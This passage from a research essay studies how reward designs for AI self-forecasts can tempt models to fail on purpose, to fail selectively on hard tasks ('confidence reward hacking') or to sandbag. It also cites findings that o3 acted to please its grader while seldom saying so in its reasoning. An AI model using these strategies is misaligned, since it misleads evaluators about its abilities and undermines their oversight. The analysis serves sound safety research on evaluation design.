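Complete failure earns 0, and full effort earns a(w − 1 + a), where a is the system's ability and w is the weight. Partial effort is never the best choice, because the graph of the reward against q curves upwards and so is highest at one of its two ends. Full effort is therefore the best choice if w is greater than 1 − a. A system with an ability of 60% needs a weight above 0.4, and a weight of 1 is enough at every ability above zero.

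The table shows how much a system gains by trying its best and forecasting honestly instead of failing on purpose and forecasting 0. A negative number means it does better by failing.

| Ability | Brier loss, w = 0 | Brier loss, w = 0.5 | Brier loss, w = 1 | Log score, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 40% | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.06 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
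| 80% | −0.16 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the log score and a weight of 1, a system with an ability below about 65% still gains by failing. A larger weight helps, but no weight is large enough for every ability. The weight has to exceed about 3.3 for an ability of 10% and about 5.6 for an ability of 1%, and the required weight keeps rising as the ability approaches zero.

Damani and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Write S(p, 1) for the penalty after a correct answer with a forecast of p, and S(p, 0) for the penalty after a wrong one. If S is a proper scoring rule, the combined reward favours the answer most likely to be correct, together with an honest forecast, provided that

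S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ w for every p.

To see why, consider a system whose forecast equals its success rate, p. If it raises that rate slightly, each extra correct answer earns w but replaces the penalty for a wrong answer with the penalty for a correct one. Adjusting the forecast to match the new rate makes no difference to first order, because the forecast was already the best one. The condition therefore ensures that a higher success rate never lowers the reward. For Brier loss, the difference between the penalties is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. For the log score, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. If the tester only accepted forecasts between 1% and 99%, the difference would be at most about 4.6, so a weight of that size would work.

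*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* gives a simpler test that also covers rewards for correctness that vary with the forecast. A proper reward is safe at every ability level if, when the forecast is near zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. With Brier loss, the correct answer earns about w − 1 and the wrong one about 0, so w must be at least 1.

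One safe alternative gives a score of p for a correct answer and p + log(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the system's forecast probability of being correct. As with the log score, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as p approaches 1, but here the system cannot raise its score by failing on purpose.

The safe rewards are equivalent to a series of bets, an interpretation based on a quiz format that Kalai and colleagues proposed. With Brier loss and a weight of 1, the system faces one small bet for every threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer wins an amount proportional to 1 − t, and a wrong answer loses an amount proportional to t, so the bet is worth taking only if the chance of success is above t. A system that forecasts 60% accepts every bet with a threshold below 0.6. If it refuses all the bets, it earns nothing, and if it fails on purpose, it loses every bet it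 accepted. Deliberate failure therefore can't earn more than zero, while an honest attempt has a positive expected reward.

### Failing only on the hard tasks

If the weight is too small, a system may deliberately fail hard tasks while still trying on easy ones, which can make its forecasts look better on every common measure. Suppose a system has an ability of 90% on half of 100 tasks and 30% on the other half. With Brier loss and a weight of 0.5, it gains by trying on the first half and deliberately failing the second. The table shows the expected results.

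| | Tries on every task | Fails on the hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 45 |
| Average Brier loss | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.95 |

A tester who judged only the forecasts would prefer the second system, although it solves a quarter fewer tasks. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* calls this behaviour "confidence reward hacking" and reports experiments in which models trained on ordinary question sets failed selectively when the reward let them gain by it. Models trained with safe rewards resisted it.

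Even a safe reward may give a system little reason to try on very hard tasks. With Brier loss and a weight of 1, an honest attempt gains only a², or 0.0025 points for an ability of 5%. If an attempt reduced the system's score by 0.01 points, perhaps because of a penalty for long reasoning, the system would do better to skip every task with an ability below 10%. A weight of 2 lowers that threshold to about 1%.

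*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, warns that learning may be sensitive to the mix of training data under Brier loss with a weight of 1 on correctness, because the lowest reward for a correct answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one. It proposes a reward that gives at least 1 point for every correct answer and at most 0 for every wrong one. Raising the weight on correctness to 2 while keeping Brier loss would create the same gap.

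*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) uses a cruder score, which only checks whether confidence is above or below a threshold. A correct answer earns one point. The model also gains β if it is confident and correct or unconfident and wrong, and loses β otherwise. If an honest answer has probability a of being correct, giving it with low confidence has an expected reward of β + a(1 − 2β). Deliberately failing with low confidence earns β, which is higher only if β is above one half.

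This reward also depends on the model's earlier results. The model receives an extra penalty for a wrong answer to a question it previously always answered correctly, and an extra reward for a correct answer to one it previously always failed. The penalty discourages the model from deliberately failing questions it has shown it can solve.

### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward, with Brier loss and a weight of 1, on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model generated an answer, then a discussion of its uncertainty and a confidence level. They trained another copy of the model with a reward only for correct answers.

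| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a test of 1,000 questions. In a similar experiment on mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 72.9% and 72.7%. These averages show no sign that the models learned to fail on purpose. They could have done so by planning a wrong answer and a forecast of 0 together, even though the forecast came after the answer.

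The model rewarded only for correct answers had a Brier loss of 0.37 on HotpotQA, the same as if it had forecast 100% every time. Training with the combined reward lowered the loss to 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.24 it would have scored by always forecasting its average success rate. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting the model's overall confidence, though an AUROC of 0.69 shows that it also learned to tell some successes from failures.

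These results do not show what a smaller weight would have done. Damani and colleagues warn that training only on forecast accuracy could teach larger models to give wrong answers with zero confidence. They also tried rewards that allow this strategy, but *On the effectiveness of reward functions* reports that they found no clear cases of it when they trained for correctness and calibration together.

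A tester can also train a separate model to forecast the first model's results. Because this forecaster doesn't control the answers, it can't make them easier to predict. Damani and colleagues' best separate forecaster had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, close to the 0.03 of the model trained with the combined reward, and it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones on the mathematics problems. But on datasets unlike its training questions, its AUROC was at most 0.60, compared with 0.68 for the combined-reward model.

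### When the system also reads its forecast

The combined reward works as intended if the forecast doesn't affect the system's ability. Otherwise, a reward for correct answers can make exaggeration worse. Suppose the earlier response function, 0.64 + 0.2p, now gives the highest success rate the system can reach after forecasting p, and the system can choose to do worse. The table shows its best strategy for different weights, with Brier loss. The only honest forecast at full effort is 80%.

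| Weight for a correct answer | Best forecast | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 93% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 84% |
| 1 | 100% | 84% |

Without a reward for correct answers, the system fails on purpose. When that reward has a weight of 1, the system answers as well as it can but overstates its success rate by 16 percentage points, because a higher forecast helps it earn the reward. A weight of 0.2 is just enough to prevent deliberate failure here and causes less exaggeration, but it would be too small for harder tasks. If the system makes its forecast in a separate run, a weight of 1 prevents deliberate failure without giving it a reason to exaggerate.

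### Forecasts of a total score

Soviet planners faced a similar problem with factories. If a factory's bonus depended on beating its production target, the manager had a reason to understate the factory's capacity to get an easier target. In 1971, the planners introduced a scheme that let the factory choose its own target and paid more for an ambitious one. Weitzman (1976) analysed the scheme in *The new Soviet incentive model*.

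Applied to a test, the scheme pays the system for its forecast F and then adjusts the payment according to its actual score Y:

- If Y is at least F, the payment is βF + α(Y − F).
- If Y is below F, the payment is βF − γ(F − Y).

The rates must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. The original scheme also had a fixed starting bonus, which doesn't affect the incentives. Suppose the rates are 0.5, 1 and 2, and the system knows it can solve exactly 72 of 100 problems.

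| Forecast | Payment for the forecast | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | +6 | 66 |
| 72 | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| 80 | 80 | −16 | 64 |

The honest forecast scores highest. A low forecast loses points because each correct answer beyond the forecast earns only half a point instead of a full point. A high forecast loses points because the system is penalized two points for each correct answer it falls short by. Failing on purpose doesn't help either. If the system forecast 60 and then stopped at 60, it would score 60 instead of 66.

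Under uncertainty, the system does best to forecast below its expected score. Raising the forecast by one problem gains β − α = 0.5 if the score turns out to be high enough, and loses γ − β = 1 if it doesn't. The gains and losses balance when the score is twice as likely to reach the forecast as to miss it. In general, the best forecast satisfies

P(Y ≥ F) = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With these rates, the probability is 1/1.5, or two-thirds, so the best forecast is the 33rd percentile of the possible scores. If the system has a 72% chance of solving each of 100 problems independently, it should forecast 70. A tester who wants the median can set the other two rates at equal distances from β, for example by using 0.5, 1 and 1.5 as the three rates.

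The tester can also choose the rates to suit how the forecast will be used. Weitzman recommends setting β to the value of a promised unit, α to the value of an unexpected one, and γ to the loss from a missing one. If other people will rely on the system reaching its forecast, a high γ makes sense because it leads to cautious forecasts that the system usually meets.

Under this scheme, a forecast can still influence the result. Weitzman considers a factory that can make up a shortfall through extra effort. If that effort costs less than the penalty γ, the factory always produces at least its target. With a cost of 1.5 per unit and the rates above, it would choose a target that ordinary effort reaches half the time and work harder the other half. A tester would then see that the system never fell short of its forecast, but might not realise how much extra effort that took.

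A system may also stop at its forecast to save effort, even if it could solve more problems. Each correct answer beyond the forecast earns only 0.5 points, so the system will stop there if the effort of solving another problem outweighs that reward. The tester can avoid this by setting α high enough to outweigh the effort, provided that α stays below β.

### Consequences beyond the score

Weitzman's analysis covers only one round of payments. Planners tended to set a higher target after a good year, which gave factories a reason to hold back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analyses this as a trade-off between a higher reward now and higher targets later. The 1971 scheme was meant to weaken the effect by fixing the rates for five years.

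There is little evidence on how well the scheme worked. In 1976, Weitzman noted scattered reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding or applying it, and that planners were sometimes unsure how strictly to enforce it. Grigoriadis concludes in lecture slides that letting factories propose their own targets did not work in practice, because good results still led to higher targets. Modern companies that publish earnings forecasts have a similar opportunity to manage their results, since they can sometimes move sales or costs between quarters.

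An AI system might likewise hold back if it expected a good result to lead to harder tests, restrictions or retraining. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities.

The combined reward prevents deliberate failure only if it outweighs the outside benefit of failing. With Brier loss, a weight of 1 and an ability of 60%, honest effort earns 0.36 points more than deliberate failure. If the outside benefit exceeded that, the system would fail deliberately. By Oka and colleagues' argument, it would still forecast its failure accurately if the benefit depended only on the result. If the benefit also depended on the forecast, an accurate forecast would no longer be guaranteed. For example, a system that wanted to appear weak but not uncooperative might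 forecast moderate success and then fail.

### Do trained models pursue their scores?

These incentives matter only if models respond to them. A model can learn behaviour that scores well without representing the score. But in experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 responded to what it believed about the grader, breaking its promise far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded completing the task.

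Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in choices unrelated to honesty, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and OpenAI's leadership as training went on. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average in the ordinary version and by 86 points in a version that researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

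The models did not always explain what they were doing. On evaluations designed to reveal this tendency, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of runs but mentioned the grader in their reasoning in only 30–32%. A tester who only searched a model's reasoning for plans to fail could miss some cases.

These experiments concern coding and broken promises, not forecasts, so they do not show that a model would work out that it could gain by failing on purpose and forecasting 0.

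Researchers could test this directly with the same method. They would train one copy of a model on documents describing a grader that rewards only accurate forecasts and users who care only about correct answers, and another copy on documents that reverse these preferences. Both copies would then answer questions that the original model gets right about 60% of the time and forecast their results.

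A model that pursued the grader's score would leave many answers blank and forecast 0 in the first case but try its best in the second, while a model that served its users would do the opposite. The documents need to describe both the grader and the users because Højmark and colleagues found in early trials that a model that learns only what one of them wants may assume the other wants it too.

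## Training a model on forecasts of itself

Current models forecast themselves poorly, so a developer might train them to do better. The developer measures how a model behaves, trains it to predict those measurements, and then checks its predictions. But the same parameters produce both the predictions and the behaviour, so this training can accidentally change the behaviour. The model may then be predicting how it behaved before the training.

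Suppose a model abandons a correct answer 40% of the time when challenged. A developer trains it to forecast 40%, and the training lowers the true rate to 30%. The developer can then go back to the original model and train it to forecast 30% instead. If the true rate after that training is 28%, the forecast is only 2 points too high, and another round would bring it closer. If the number in the training examples didn't affect the behaviour, the true rate after the second round would again be 30%, and the forecast would be correct. This loop can arise even if the model never reads its own forecast.

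### Predicting single responses

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed the experiment that later studies build on. They asked each model to predict properties of its own responses, such as the second character of an answer or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They ran each prompt separately to find the true answer, then trained the model on 30,000 of these questions and answers. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

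Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own responses from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, on kinds of prompt left out of the training. The models could have achieved this by learning patterns in the examples, so the researchers also trained each model to predict the other. GPT-4o correctly predicted 31.8% of Llama's responses, and Llama correctly predicted 36.6% of GPT-4o's. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

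Binder and colleagues had already noticed that training shifted Llama's behaviour slightly, so they trained GPT-4o on the responses of the trained Llama instead of the original. This should have favoured GPT-4o, because it learned from the behaviour it would have to predict, while Llama had learned from its own behaviour before training.

The researchers then deliberately changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself. They trained it on 1,000 responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about its own responses. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new response 35.4% of the time and its old one 21.7%, so the predictions had partly followed the change.

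Even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Llama learned to predict with 74.5% accuracy whether a hint or a follow-up question would change its answer, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. The training did not consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge or on tests of deliberate underperformance.

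Forecasting a test result is harder than any of these tasks in one respect. A model can predict the second character of its answer from the answer alone, but to predict whether the answer is correct, it also needs some idea of the truth, which Binder and colleagues point out it cannot access directly.

### Predicting rates of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict rates instead of single responses. They used Anthropic's model-written evaluations, which ask whether a model agrees with various statements or would behave in certain ways. Answering "yes" endorses the behaviour in some questions and rejects it in others. They measured how much more often each model endorsed a behaviour when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". They chose this gap because it varies a good deal between models, so a model cannot predict it well from general knowledge of AI systems.

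In each training example, the model saw several questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's measured rate. After training, the researchers measured its behaviour again and tested its predictions on 40 question categories left out of training. The table shows the correlations between predicted and measured gaps, and how much the gaps changed (0.10 is 10 percentage points).

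| Model | Untrained model predicting itself | Trained model predicting its new behaviour | Trained model predicting its old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

After training, all four models were better at predicting their own behaviour. Qwen's predictions, however, matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Gemma and DeepSeek changed so little that each model's predictions fitted its old and new behaviour about equally well.

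Llama's figures conflict with the paper's text. In the table, Llama's predictions match its new behaviour much better than its old behaviour, but Blandfort and Pawar write that they partly describe the old behaviour. They also call the score for the new behaviour a conservative estimate, because they measured that behaviour on only 100 questions. Llama's two scores may be swapped in the table. If so, the models that changed most would also be the ones whose predictions lagged furthest behind their new behaviour.

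Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. The aim is to find measurements that still describe the model after it has trained on them. The table covers one round of the loop, and Gemma was already close to a fixed point.

Training can also make a model easier to predict without giving it any self-knowledge. In an evaluation of demographic bias, training raised the correlation between Gemma's predictions and its behaviour by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that could reflect self-knowledge. The same calculation gives gains of 0.06 to 0.14 for the other three models. There was no consistent gain in predicting exam accuracy, the behaviour closest to an ordinary test score.

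Training models to predict their single responses didn't help them predict rates. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on newer models, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its predicted and measured rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

The researchers suspect that models struggle to combine many possible responses into one rate. To check this, they propose asking a model for a forecast on each item, averaging those forecasts, and comparing the average with a single forecast made after the model has seen all the items. If the average is more accurate, testers should ask for item-by-item forecasts and average them themselves.

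### Explanations that follow the model's behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's descriptions can keep up with its behaviour even when the training examples are out of date. They asked models how their answer would change if one part of a prompt, the cue, were removed. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, and they trained it separately on three tasks:

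- **Exam questions**, where the cue was a hint suggesting an answer.
- **Reddit stories**, where the model judged the writer's conduct and the cue was an instruction framing the story.
- **Requests the model might refuse**, where the cue was a description of the user's role.

The correct explanations came from the original model's behaviour and stayed the same throughout training. If the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, the explanation in the training example is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the model answers B in both cases after some training, that explanation no longer describes its behaviour.

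The training minimised the sum of two terms:

loss = −log P(explanation) + λ × KL(original behaviour, current behaviour)

The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the explanation in the training example. The second term penalises changes in behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current model's probabilities for its ordinary answers have moved from the original model's, and is zero if they are identical. The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments.

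On new prompts, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than the original model's behaviour. Where the two behaviours called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on exam questions, 82% on Reddit stories and 63% on refusals. When the researchers removed the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better.

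One possible explanation is that training had made the model's behaviour simpler. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the trained model. The copy gave the right explanation for 78.5% of exam questions, compared with about 88% for the trained model explaining itself. The trained model had also scored 78.5% when explaining the original, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn.

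The researchers also tested whether the model uses the same internal processing to answer a question and to explain its answer. They paired exam questions that had the same hint, where the hint changed the model's answer to one question but not the other. They copied the internal activity at one layer and one position in the text from the first run into the second, and measured how far this moved the answer. Then they did the same while the model was explaining its answer. If the processing is shared, a copy that strongly affects the answer should also strongly affect the explanation.

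Across layers and positions, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. The evidence was weaker for the answer the model would give without the hint, because there the effects were related only when the researchers copied activity in one direction.

The training explanations didn't have to come from the same model. Guo and colleagues replaced them with explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, which matched the original Qwen's behaviour only 53% of the time. Qwen's explanations still fit its own behaviour better than that of either original model, although their accuracy on its own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%.

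In another experiment, they added nonsense questions with made-up answers to the usual training. The model learned to answer these questions, but its training included no explanations of those answers. It still explained its behaviour correctly on 90.5% of them, and on 79.8% of new nonsense questions. Like Binder and colleagues' GPT-4o, it could describe newly learned behaviour without being trained to describe it.

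### Why the two studies differ

The penalty is probably one reason Guo and colleagues got a better result than Blandfort and Pawar, who describe no such penalty. Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they rewrote the training explanations at every step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. The model's own explanations matched its behaviour when at least 70% of the training explanations agreed with it, but their accuracy fell sharply when 60% or fewer did. The penalty may help by keeping the old training explanations mostly true.

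But that threshold isn't general, because the researchers had raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. They raised it because even many wrong examples did little harm at the usual rate. Larger learning rates also moved behaviour further from the original and made the training examples less accurate, yet the explanations' advantage on current behaviour grew. Guo and colleagues treat this as evidence against their own account.

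The training method also matters. Blandfort and Pawar used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a smaller set of added ones. When Guo and colleagues tried LoRA with small additions (rank 80 or less), the effect disappeared even though behaviour drifted less than in full training, so keeping behaviour close to the original is not enough to produce the effect. It returned at rank 96 and was strongest at 256, the highest rank they tried.

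The models also had different tasks. Guo and colleagues' model explained its response to a prompt it could see, much as in Binder and colleagues' experiment, while Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted a rate over many questions. A researcher could separate the effects of task and training method by training a model on Blandfort and Pawar's rates with full training and a behaviour penalty. If its forecasts still lagged behind its behaviour, predicting rates would be the more likely obstacle. A test score is also a rate, so this experiment would be the most informative for testers.

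### Training the forecast alone

In these experiments, training affects behaviour by accident. A different problem arises when the forecast influences the result and training rewards the model for using that influence. Treutlein and Hudson, who co-wrote the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, show that the outcome depends on what the training rule holds fixed.

Perdomo and colleagues introduced repeated retraining in 2020. The developer records the results that follow the current forecast, then picks the forecast that would have scored best on those results:

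pₜ₊₁ = the p that maximises S(p, f(pₜ)) = f(pₜ)

The equality holds because S is strictly proper. The rule amounts to replacing each forecast with the success rate it produced, so it converges under the slope conditions given earlier for repeated revision.

A developer can instead move the forecast a small step in the direction that improves its score, treating the success rate as fixed:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + αg′(pₜ)(f(pₜ) − pₜ)

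Here α sets the size of the step and g′ is the second derivative of G, the expected score of a true forecast. The calculation ignores the effect of p on f(p), which programmers call a stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson prove that this rule converges from nearby to any fixed point where f has a slope below 1, provided that f and G are smooth enough, g′ is positive at the fixed point and the steps are small. That includes fixed points where f has a steep negative slope, near which repeated retraining would overshoot by more each time.

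If the developer includes the forecast's effect on the result, the rule becomes

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + α[g′(pₜ)(f(pₜ) − pₜ) + g(pₜ)f′(pₜ)].

The extra term improves the score of forecasts that make the result more predictable. The table compares the three rules for the earlier response function, f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p, using the quadratic score and α = 0.25.

| Updates made | Repeated retraining | Stop-gradient | Effect on the result included |
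|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.788 | 0.692 | 0.704 |
| 3 | 0.798 | 0.735 | 0.763 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.777 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.889 |
| 20 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.900 |

Repeated retraining and the stop-gradient rule both reach the honest forecast of 0.80, while the third rule reaches the score-maximising forecast of 0.90. The two gradient rules take the same first step from 0.50 because, at that forecast, a small change in the success rate doesn't affect the expected quadratic score.

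Ordinary supervised training acts as a stop-gradient because it treats each recorded success or failure as a fixed label. Suppose each success moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards 100%, and each failure moves it a tenth of the way towards 0%. At a forecast of 90%, a success raises the forecast by 1 percentage point and a failure lowers it by 9. If the true success rate at that forecast is 82%, the forecast falls by an average of 0.8 points per attempt. At a forecast of 80%, a success adds 2 points and a failure removes 8, so if the true success rate is also 80%, the changes cancel out on average.

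When there are several fixed points, the one that such training reaches depends on where it starts, as with repeated revision in the bank-run example. If there is no fixed point, training cannot create one. Under the threshold rule that gives tools to a model forecasting below 50%, training raises forecasts below the threshold and lowers those above it, so the forecasts hover around 50% without ever being right.

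### Reinforcement learning on the score

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different forecasts and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn above-average scores. With the same response function and enough attempts, the model would come to forecast 0.90 more often than 0.80, even if it did not represent how its forecast affects the result. The difference in average score is small, so training might end before this happens, but the model would learn the preference more easily if its forecast had a stronger effect on the result.

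A developer can accidentally restore the same incentive, for example by training several models with a stop-gradient and others without, then keeping the one with the best average score. That procedure would favour a model that forecasts 0.90 over one that honestly forecasts 0.80. Treutlein and Hudson give a similar warning about automated searches for training settings.

To avoid the problem, the developer can use reinforcement learning for the task and supervised training for the forecast. For example, the model could learn to predict the word "success" or "failure", and the developer could read the forecast from the probability the model gives each word. This removes the reward for influencing the result, but training the forecast could still change the model's behaviour by accident.

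Some theoretical work judges a learner by its regret, which is the score it lost compared with a better forecaster. When forecasts influence results, the ranking of forecasts can depend on how regret is defined. Treutlein and Hudson score the better forecaster on the results that the learner's own forecasts produced. With the quadratic score, the expected regret per attempt is then (p − f(p))², where f(p) is the chance of success after a forecast of p. This is zero for a forecast of 0.80 and 0.0064 for 0.90. If the better forecaster is instead scored on the results its own forecasts would have produced, a forecast of 0.90 has no regret and 0.80 has a regret of 0.006.

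Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under their own definition, average regret shrinks to zero if and only if the average forecast error does, provided that f is continuous and the scores don't vary too wildly. The forecasts may keep moving between fixed points instead of converging. Under the threshold rule, every forecast misses by at least 20 points, so regret never falls below 0.04 per attempt.

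### Forecasting the outcome of whole episodes

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applies reinforcement learning to an agent's forecasts of its success on long tasks. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based world. After choosing each action, the agent stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. In every round of training, it attempted each task six times, and the result of each attempt became the label for every forecast made during that attempt. Because the labels came from the current agent's own attempts, they reflected changes in its behaviour during training.

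The reward combined success on the task with a score for the forecast, much like Damani and colleagues' reward. The agent stated its forecast after choosing its action. By the study's definition, the agent sees its earlier actions at later steps but not its earlier forecasts, so its forecasts could do little to influence the result. The success rate stayed at about 20%, so there was no sign that the agent had learned to fail on purpose.

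Four versions of the reward reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Most of this improvement probably came from learning how rare success was. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The untrained agent's average forecast was 47.5%, and training lowered it to between 8% and 16%. Always forecasting 5.7% would have given a Brier loss of 0.054, and the trained agents' losses were between 0.044 and 0.054.

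Two versions of the reward also included a bonus for forecasts near 50%, to keep forecasts from all collapsing to 0 or 1. The bonus was 0.4c(1 − c) for a forecast of c, which made the reward improper. One of the two versions used the ordinary Brier loss, so its best forecast was (q + 0.2)/1.4 for a true success rate of q, or about 18% when q is 5.7%. The bonus may explain why these two versions had calibration errors of 0.115 and 0.114. The other two versions, which instead rewarded forecasts for differing from the average forecast for the same task, had errors of 0.054 and 0.053.

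The study also breaks down what the agent learned about its chances. A forecast can be higher on successful attempts because the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or of how long the attempt has lasted. Long attempts usually fail, so a program that only lowers its forecast at every step distinguished successful attempts from failed ones better than the untrained agent did, and at least as well as the trained agents, when scored over whole attempts. Over the first three steps, however, it was no better than chance. The table shows the agents' AUROC at the start of an attempt.

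| Comparison | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts, first step only | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
| All attempts, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Different tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

The agents showed no clear improvement when attempts at the same task were compared, which removes the effect of difficulty. The data are limited, because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training. In TextWorld, a second text-based world, the AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps (95% interval 0.01 to 0.13). The agent's success rate there also rose, from 15% to 26%.

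The study also trained agents on recordings of the untrained agent's attempts, without letting them act. Their forecasts had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.85 across three environments. These scores came from tests on further recordings of the untrained agent, so they do not show how well a trained agent would predict its own attempts.

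## Separating the forecast from the result, and deciding what counts

A tester can keep a self-forecast from influencing its result by hiding the forecast until the test is over. If people need to read it earlier, the tester can ask for a separate forecast for each way they might respond, or score two forecasters against each other. Every design still allows some influence, which matters when deciding which forecasts count as evidence of self-knowledge.

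### Sealed forecasts

A sealed forecast stays hidden from both the test-taker and the testers until the result is in. The procedure is:

1. The tester fixes the tasks, tools, time limits and grading rules.
2. One instance of the model forecasts its chance of success on every task.
3. A program stores the forecasts and shows them to nobody.
4. Fresh instances, with no forecast in their context, attempt every task.
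5. After grading, the program releases the forecasts and scores them.

A forecast that nobody has seen can't affect the result, so the response function f is flat. There is then only one honest forecast, and a strictly proper scoring rule favours it. Under the earlier threshold rule, the tester gave the model extra tools if it forecast below 50%. With sealed forecasts, the tester has to decide whether to provide the tools before seeing the forecast, so the honest forecast is 70% with them or 30% without.

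The drawback is that nobody can act on the forecast. The tester pays for attempts that the model predicted would fail, and can't give those tasks to a person instead.

Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that information can also leak through related questions. Suppose a tester seals the forecasts for one set of database tasks but reads those for a similar set, sees that they are low, and gives the model a better database tool for both. The sealed forecasts were probably low too, so the tester has in effect acted on them. To avoid this, the tester should seal forecasts for similar tasks together.

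Sealing does not stop a system from forecasting 0 and then failing every task on purpose. The tester still has to reward correct answers enough to prevent that.

### Forecasts scored only when nobody reads them

A tester who wants to use most of the forecasts can seal only a few of them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for a powerful AI system that only answers questions but might manipulate people through its answers. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

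1. The system gives an answer, and a random draw decides whether anybody will read it.
2. In a small share of cases, nobody reads the answer. A program waits for the outcome and rewards the system using a proper scoring rule.
3. In all other cases, people read the answer, and the system's reward is zero whatever happens.

The system can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't earn one by influencing readers. Its best answer is therefore the outcome it expects if the answer goes unread.

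Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody read the prediction, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction if people did. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when the predictions went unread, but not when people read them. The prediction for that company would have had to be 10.5 to be correct after people read it.

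Under the threshold rule, with no tools by default, this design rewards a forecast of 30%. A tester who reads that forecast provides the tools, and the model then succeeds 70% of the time. The forecast looks 40 points too low, even though it correctly identified a task on which the model needed help. Such forecasts can be checked for accuracy only in cases where the tester doesn't read them. When a model forecasts its own performance, the instance taking the test must not read the forecast in those cases either.

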